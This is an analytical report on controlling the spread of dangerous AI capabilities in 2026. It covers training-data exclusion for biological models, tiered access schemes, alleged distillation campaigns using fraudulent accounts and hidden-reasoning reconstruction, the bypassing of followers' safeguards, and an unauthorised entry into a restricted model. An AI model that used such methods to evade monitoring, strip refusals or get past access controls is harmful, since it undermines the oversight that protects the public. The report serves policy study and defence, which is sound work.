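Other researchers have filtered out toxic or generally harmful text with poorer results, and some of their models were easier to trick afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. The facts that O'Brien's team filtered out were precise and came from a small share of the documents. Similarly, in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, a model trained without most of the text about AI still made many of the harmful choices.

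The more documents contain a fact, the more likely a filter is to miss at least one of them. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents that contain a certain fact and its mistakes are independent. If the fact appears in k documents, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 1% for one document, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The same formula describes the unilateralist's curse, with actors instead of documents. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because one surviving document may not be enough for a model to learn from. But they suggest that filters work best on knowledge that few people have written down.

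The experiment used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. Stronger attacks than the ones they tried may exist. In 2025 several leading developers mentioned filtering their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how well it worked.

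### Managed access to biological models

Some biological models are useful because they contain the dangerous knowledge. A model that predicts how an emerging virus will spread can help people design a vaccine, and leaving viruses out would defeat its purpose. Several groups have proposed controlling who can use such models.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes four levels of risk. The report, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, draws on interviews with developers and security experts. The framework's rules are stricter for downloading a model than for using it through an API.

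| Risk | Example | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes, untested in the laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
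| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

An identified, legitimate user would need little more than a working email address and a link to a relevant institution. To show a reason for access, the user might join a video call or show an identity card, and give evidence of a connection to science, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would check the funding and perhaps call a colleague. Downloads at levels 3 and 4 would come with a licence that forbids passing the model on, mainly to guard against carelessness.

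When Evo 2 came out, it resembled the example for level 2. Under these rules, anyone could still have queried it, but only identified users could have downloaded the weights. An API also lets the developer watch for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would probably have met the requirements for level 3, since it had a relevant mission and a publication record. The checks are much better at keeping out people with no connection to science than at stopping a qualified person who means harm.

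Bloomfield and colleagues want to control data instead of models. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference. The proposal sorts data into five levels. The lowest contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions, while the highest covers findings about what makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form. Scientists could work with the most sensitive data only in "trusted research environments", secure computer systems that run the scientists' programs and release only checked results. The weights of any model trained on such data would also have to stay inside.

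If this worked, exclusion would last longer, because a person who wanted to restore what a developer had left out of an open-weight model would have trouble getting the data. The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can take back what is already public. Research environments of this type already handle health records in England and elsewhere, but nobody has shown that they can support training large AI models.

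Other proposals concern timing. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for weighing risks and benefits early in development. *The time window before biological AI spreads* focuses on the period between a model's completion and its release, and recommends that evaluators consider what the model could do if given additional data. This is sensible because testing only the finished model would have made Evo 2's data exclusion look more durable than it was.

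Parts of this are already happening. Google DeepMind lets anyone query AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to its own data and models. NTI intends to define its risk levels more clearly and build a platform to show how the checks would work.

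### Objections from researchers who need open tools

Science depends on others being able to check results, and most journals and many funders require authors to publish their data and tools. Several developers told Carter and Butchello that they had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. Brixi and colleagues favor openness because anyone can examine, reproduce and improve a fully open model. Others have since used Evo 2 to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and of farm animals, and one group made a compact version that needs about 500 times less time and memory for its purpose. Much of this would have been harder, and some of it impossible, through an API that offered only standard queries.

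Virologists have a more specific complaint, that exclusion removes the subject they study. Some have trained models on viruses anyway and argue that the risk is low. *Protein Set Transformer* points out that only 0.2% of the viruses in its data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* includes human pathogens but argues that its models only analyse sequences and don't write new ones. This lowers the risk, but less than it might appear, because such a model can still score what another program proposes, as MegaSyn's toxicity predictor did.

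Checks on users also cost money and can be unfair. A university group with little funding and frequent changes of staff may be unable to keep them running for years. Judgments of who is legitimate tend to favour well-known institutions in rich countries over newer and poorer ones, and a platform run by the American government might put off scientists elsewhere. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees feared that researchers who gave their names might become targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Ekins, whose experiment did much to start the discussion, worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

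Carter and Butchello reply that open weights are of little use to scientists who lack the computers or skills to run them, so a free and simple API could reach more people than a download. This answers the complaint about poorer institutions fairly well if someone pays for the API, but it doesn't help researchers who need to alter the model itself or who don't trust whoever keeps the list of approved users. Carter and Butchello also expect fewer models at the higher risk levels than at the lower ones, and one person they interviewed wanted people, not just automated checks, to judge which users are legitimate. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, when sharing matters most, but researchers preparing for the next outbreak would still have to apply for access.

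### Narrow and general predictors

Exclusion works better for a model like Evo 2 than for a general language model. Evo 2 learned from one type of data, and its makers could remove a whole category of it by name. A user who studies bacteria or cancer genes loses little. A general model is supposed to help medical students, journalists and vaccine researchers, all of whom have good reasons to ask about viruses. It can also make up for a gap by inferring the missing fact from related ones, finding it with a search tool or reading it in the user's question.

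Even a narrow predictor can infer what its makers left out. MegaSyn generated nerve agents that were missing from its training data because it had learned enough from other substances. Removing a list of known dangers is not enough if closely related substances stay in the data. Evo 2's makers removed the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, most of which are harmless to people, and then checked that the model could not predict those genomes well.

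Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their data levels. They assume that a model can acquire a dangerous ability only from data closely related to it. If large models generalise well from limited kinds of data, the levels would need revision. Some models already predict the fitness of viruses from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the proposal would restrict most tightly.

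Excluding dangerous knowledge from training data probably works less well on models that reason better, because they can work out more of what is missing. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to work out much biology, so their ignorance is poor evidence that exclusion would work on the strongest models of late 2026. Scientist AI would be an especially hard case, because its training rewards finding the explanations behind the data, including ones nobody wrote down. The better that training works, the less its developers could rely on exclusion. Developers of general models therefore depend more on restricting who can use them, as some companies now do with their strongest systems. This works only until others have an equally good model.

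## Copying a strong model through its answers: the distillation dispute of 2026

A competitor can catch up with a strong model faster by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model. The competitor doesn't need to steal the weights, because the answers any customer can get are enough.

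### Why answers carry ability

The commuter's train was late on 20 of 100 mornings. If a model is trained on those mornings, the data record only "late" or "on time" for each one, and after all 100 the model's estimate of the chance of a late train will typically be off by about four percentage points. If it is trained on the predictor's answers instead, a single answer of 20% gives it the predictor's full estimate, including any error in it.

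When a student model learns from a teacher's text, training adjusts the student's weights to make each word of the teacher's answer more probable. A worked solution to a hard problem shows the student every step. Without a teacher, a developer often has to let a model try a problem many times and reward the attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs about 1,000 tries to produce one good solution to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds half the time needs about two.

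Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small distillation project in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

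The answers are cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $25,000. The developer still needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. The student mostly gains the skills that the questions covered, not all of the teacher's abilities.

### Why safeguards can get lost

Copying a commercial model through its answers leaves many of its safeguards behind. The original developer keeps the filters that screen questions, the staff who watch for abuse and the power to close accounts. The answers do include refusals, but a student model learns to refuse only if its developer asks dangerous questions and keeps the refusals as training examples. A developer who wants a model that programs better asks about code instead. A student trained on Scientist AI's probabilities would likewise learn to estimate harm without learning to withhold answers.

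Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original safeguards. This prediction is plausible, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support it. A lab that copies a model can also add its own guardrails, which may serve other purposes. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from such topics.

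A developer that copies a skill but neglects the safeguards is careless, and its customers may include malicious users whom the original developer would have turned away.

### What American companies and agencies allege

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI says DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect its models' outputs automatically and reached the models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

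Eleven days later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

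Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Lawfare recounts that Google also reported an attack in February, with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

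The US government then took up the complaint. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the allegations against each, including that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

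The agencies also called DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. The amount DeepSeek paid for the answers probably matters little, since even ten billion tokens would cost only $250,000 at the price assumed above. The objection makes more sense if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

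### How much of this is established

The best evidence that Chinese developers train on American models' answers comes from the developers themselves. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. OpenAI's terms allow some exceptions, and Anthropic can give permission.

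The large campaigns are still only alleged. Outsiders can't inspect the account records behind the claims, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The September advisory isn't fully independent confirmation, because the agencies repeat the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch and cite the industry's own disclosures about networks of fake accounts. But the allegations are detailed and several companies report similar behaviour, so large-scale collection probably took place, even if particular figures or names turn out to be wrong.

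Evidence of the Chinese government's involvement is weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies infer the government was "likely" aware but present no direct evidence that it directed the distillation. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice. In the documents Reuters reviewed, the government encourages distillation but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

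When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side replied that it was a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. American developers are also in an awkward position, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

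The most important disagreement is over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Test scores don't settle this. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests in 2026 but poorly on simulated computer attacks. NIST, the American standards institute, measured how far models got through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Kimi K3 would then lack the skills that Claude tended not to show in its answers. But Moonshot could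 also have put less effort into hacking skills. Another evaluation, described below, found the opposite pattern in a model from Z.ai, which the agencies also accuse of distillation.

The agencies claim that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but DeepSeek had already released R1 that January, so GPT-5 could only have helped with later versions.

### Countermeasures and what they cost honest users

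Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its first defence is to check who opens an account. Resellers get around these checks. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time, mixed its requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which fraudsters exploited most, so students, security researchers and small firms bear most of the inconvenience.

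Providers can detect copying by looking for patterns across accounts, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on an ordinary request to act as an expert data analyst. The September advisory suggests watching for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately. Anthropic's figures work out to only about 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, so a per-account limit would have to be very low to stop such a campaign. Smaller projects are even harder to notice, since eight accounts with 700 exchanges each could collect the 5,000 answers that the Shanghai researchers used.

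Detectors also flag honest customers. Suppose 1,000 out of a million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everybody else. It flags 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so a provider that bans every flagged account loses about eleven honest customers for each distiller it stops. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce the number of honest customers flagged to about 100, but the detector would need stronger evidence to flag an account and would probably miss more distillers.

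Providers can also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, the most instructive part of its output, and show only a summary or the final answer. DeepSeek allegedly responded by giving Claude a finished answer and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, which would restore at least some of the lost value. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest users of a way to check the model's work.

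The agencies' most contentious proposal is that providers alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them (Hsiao, 2026, *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*). The provider could make the model reason less deeply, vary its style or have it reach a correct answer by a different route. Secrecy matters because a distiller who noticed the change would switch accounts. But a customer wrongly flagged as a distiller would get worse answers without knowing why or being able to complain. Varying the style or route does less damage than making the model reason less deeply. The agencies also want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, so providers would have to recognise these researchers and evaluators among their heavy users.

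Altered answers probably protect some subjects better than others. A distiller can run code and check mathematical results automatically, then throw away whatever fails. If the provider cuts the share of correct answers from 80% to 40%, the distiller has to ask twice as many questions to collect the same number of correct answers. Legal advice and forecasts about distant events are much harder to check, so bad answers are more likely to end up in the student's training data.

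According to longform.social, Anthropic's Fable 5 redirects suspected extraction attempts to the weaker Opus 4.8. A distiller could still learn from Opus 4.8, but would not get Fable 5's full ability.

There seem to be no public figures on how much any of these measures reduces distillation. Anthropic described its improved defences in February, yet the agencies later accused Moonshot of using answers from Fable 5, a newer model, to train Kimi K3. If the accusation is right, the defences may have made copying harder but did not prevent it. Companies could catch more copying by sharing data about suspicious accounts, which Anthropic says it does. SecureWorld notes, however, that competing laboratories have no established way to share data as broadly as the agencies want.

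### How long the head start lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

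When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It later grew to 93 days because another 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The 93-day figure measures how old the best downloadable technology is. For a defender, the 64-day figure matters more because it measures the time between the closed model's release and the day anyone could download an equal one.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group with its own general index, finds an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag is

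5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

In Mozilla's data, the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The trends may not continue, especially if open developers depend on distillation, because a model gains less from copying a stronger one as the gap between them narrows.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports Epoch AI's October estimate that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, trailed the leading models by six to seven months on cybersecurity. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the gap has broadly held since then. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June and Kimi's weights from November,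 so the lag on those tests was about five months.

*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model trailed closed models by less in cybersecurity than in general ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests and finds that the lag depends on whether the test questions are public.

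| Measurement | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 on December 3 |
| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, July estimate | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
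| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The figures differ partly because they describe different models at different dates. Public tests also make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train towards questions they have seen. Long computer attacks require a model to recover from many setbacks in a row, which short questions hardly test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the remaining gap seemed to lie less in knowledge of security than in reliability over long tasks. No single figure describes the head start, and the cybersecurity figures are the most relevant to a defender worried about computer attacks.

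All these measurements may understate the lead, because companies have unreleased models. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models and acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Why leaders stay ahead while access spreads

Distillation speeds up the spread of AI abilities, which would happen anyway as cheaper chips and better training methods lower the cost of training a model to a given level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this falling cost. More actors can afford a given level of ability (the access effect), and each actor gets more ability for the same money (the performance effect). The performance effect also benefits the biggest spenders, so they can keep reaching new abilities first while older ones spread.

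A simplified version shows what this means for the head start. Suppose the cost of any given level halves every T months and the leader spends k times as much as a follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level when the cost has fallen by a factor of k, which takes

T × log₂(k) months.

If costs halve every year and the leader spends $1 billion while the follower spends $125 million, k is 8 and the follower lags by three years. After those three years, the leader can buy for $1 billion a model that would have cost $8 billion at the start.

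Actual lags are far shorter than three years. With costs halving every year, a follower would have to spend 84% as much as the leader to be only three months behind. Followers may spend that much, costs may fall faster, or followers may have a cheaper way to reach the same level, such as distillation. If distillation cuts the follower's cost by a factor of four, the effective k falls from 8 to 2 and the lag from three years to one. Copying alone can't reduce the lag to zero, because the teacher model has to exist before anyone can query it.

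Pilz and colleagues model who can afford to train a system. But once one follower releases its weights, everyone else needs only enough hardware to run them, and access spreads in a day instead of over years. The researchers conclude that leading developers should look for dangerous abilities early and share what they find, while governments prepare for those abilities to become widespread.

### What defenders can do in a few months

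The most direct use of a head start is to fix the weaknesses that attackers could exploit with the new ability. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders before comparable models were widely available, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months after the announcement, Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models with similar abilities had arrived.

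Finding a software flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can work out the flaw from the change in the code. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. The model studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. With $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read a visitor's files and stole saved passwords without the visitor clicking on anything. Defenders with a head start of several months should therefore spend part of it on delivering fixes faster.

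The months before October 2026 don't seem to have been enough. A wave of critical vulnerabilities became public in that month, which people in the field called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees it as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources are going into patching, and that the strain on emergency responders looks like a sign that the system is working. The rise in discovered vulnerabilities will still take a long time to level off.

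Software can be repaired quickly, and defenders can keep using a stronger model than their attackers have. Pathogens are harder to defend against. Four to seven months is little time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine, and a better model can't do much for people who are already infected. In biology, a head start is more useful as a warning to prepare for whole classes of disease.

### How well the followers' safeguards work

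The best evidence about safeguards comes from tests of the followers' models, whether or not distillation produced them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", so the verdict seems to depend on what evaluators test.

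Z.ai took more precautions with its next model, GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but SaferAI's test of Z.ai's older model is consistent with it.

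These failures show that a follower can match much of the leader's ability without matching its precautions, which is what a less careful actor needs. They don't prove that distillation removed any precautions, because a developer that trained entirely on its own data could have neglected refusals just as easily.

Even good safeguards would have protected mainly against carelessness, because anyone with the weights can leave out Z.ai's screening and train the model not to refuse.

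### The case for open weights

Open weights serve people whom the large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Under its licence, the recordings stay with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and the model's supplier can't change or withdraw it.

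AISI uses model weights in its own safety research, some of which it could not do through an ordinary customer account. Z.ai also argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have advanced tools for defence, not only the organisations that a few closed developers select. Fasano and colleagues criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards but accept that the model can help defenders.

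The strongest of these examples don't require a model at the frontier of hacking or biology. The cassava model, for instance, wouldn't help someone attack a hospital's network. Z.ai's argument is harder to dismiss because small teams need strong hacking tools to find flaws in their own systems, and a defender who is refused access to a closed model may have no alternative. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on how quickly defenders can install fixes, and the Firefox experiment suggests that attackers currently have more than enough time to exploit flaws before they are fixed.

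Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, so a developer should test the model thoroughly first, and possibly wait until defenders have caught up. But this doesn't justify treating all open models alike.

Open weights also limit what measures against distillation can achieve. Even if American companies stopped every distillation campaign against Claude and GPT, a less careful developer could still use Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 as a teacher. The developer would start a few months behind, but could ask as many questions as its hardware allowed without anyone seeing them.

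## Restricted release: Claude Mythos Preview and vetted access

The strongest models usually start out closed, and for some months their developer decides who may use them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI offered their best hacking models only to people and organisations they had vetted. These users could query the models but did not receive the weights.

### Answers without weights

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described this arrangement when the main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI let approved customers query but not download. A model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let customers use the tool without giving them the information.

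Shevlane separates rules about use (who may use the model, for what and how often) from measures that stop users altering or rebuilding it. Rules about use achieve little without these measures, because a user who can retrain a model can train away its refusals. Releasing only part of a system doesn't help much either. Microsoft researchers built a chatbot, DialoGPT, whose answers were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a replacement online had the whole chatbot.

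The table follows Shevlane's account of what a developer can still do in each case.

| Control | User queries the developer's model | User has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Applies at every login | Applies once, and the user can pass copies on |
| Monitoring | Possible | Impossible |
| Limits on the number of questions | Possible | Impossible |
| Refusals and filters | Developer can improve them | User can remove them |
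| Withdrawing access | Possible at any time | Unreliable, even with a licence key that expires |
| Preventing fine-tuning | Developer simply doesn't offer it | Experimental methods only |

Experimental methods for controlling a model on someone else's computer include encrypting its weights and making it fail if anyone changes them slightly. Shevlane calls such control "an uphill struggle". People who can only query a model can still distill it by training another model on its answers, and the limit on questions per user that Shevlane suggested does little to stop someone who uses thousands of accounts.

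### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

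Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon, perhaps including some that would not take precautions. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

At launch, Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic expected participants to look for flaws in their own systems and to carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the system owner's consent.

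*Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the model's safety documentation, adds that automated monitors looked for misuse by these partners but did not block their requests. Blocking work on attacks would have made the model useless for penetration testing. The arrangement therefore relied heavily on choosing the right users.

The software developer Willison found the security risks credible and thought extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's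 cybersecurity agency, also received access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants.

### The breach on launch day

A small group of outsiders in a private Discord channel gained access to the model on the day it was announced by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, and the group based its guess on information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group had reportedly been using the model continuously for about two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no sign that its core systems were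 affected.

Nobody reported a theft of weights, so Anthropic could still shut the intruders out. But a developer can only withdraw access from users it has noticed, and the monitoring seems not to have stopped these intruders for two weeks. They didn't have to get past any vetting, because they used the access of a contractor Anthropic already trusted.

### How vetted access works now

The complete ban on general use lasted nine weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its existing partners. Anthropic said the two were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed. A week earlier, the company had written that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out how quickly the company's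 position changed.

Anthropic had said it needed safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable 5's may have been strong but not precise. They passed many questions about security and biology to a weaker model, and an Anthropic manager told Axios that this would affect some legitimate work. Even so, general release changed what an attacker has to do. An outsider needed somebody's account to use Mythos Preview, whereas tricking the safeguards on Fable 5, which anyone can buy, could be enough to get much of Mythos 5's ability.

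On June 12 Anthropic suspended both models for all Glasswing partners, as Red Hot Cyber reported. The US government had ordered the suspension under its export-control powers, and Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations with the government's approval. No government could have withdrawn a downloaded model this way. But defenders who had built their work around the models also lost access overnight, even if they had done nothing wrong.

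In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. A customer can have the model scan code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs such as a patch. It probably is lower, although a list of flaws also helps an attacker. Anthropic says the service is for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code, so ownership may be hard to check.

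Security professionals who need the model itself apply to a programme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Studying malware, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack tools | Authorised tests of power grids, bank transfer systems and similar targets |
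| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show government ID and may have to take a live photograph. A small penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. At all three levels, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and physical damage, among other things. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

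Many of the rules guard against carelessness. Organisations must use multi-factor authentication and replace the keys their programs use to reach the model at least every seven days, so a key left in a public file soon stops working. At the two upper levels, they must also check their employees' backgrounds and control the devices those employees use. Organisations may not let their own customers prompt the model, which would give access to people Anthropic has not vetted.

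The checks are weaker against malicious users. A patient criminal group could register a company, wait a year and hire two certified testers, or bribe somebody at a firm that already has access. Monitoring is meant to catch such users later, so Anthropic normally keeps users' questions and answers for 30 days. However, an authorised test and a real attack can look almost the same to a monitor, because the main difference is whether the target's owner agreed to it.

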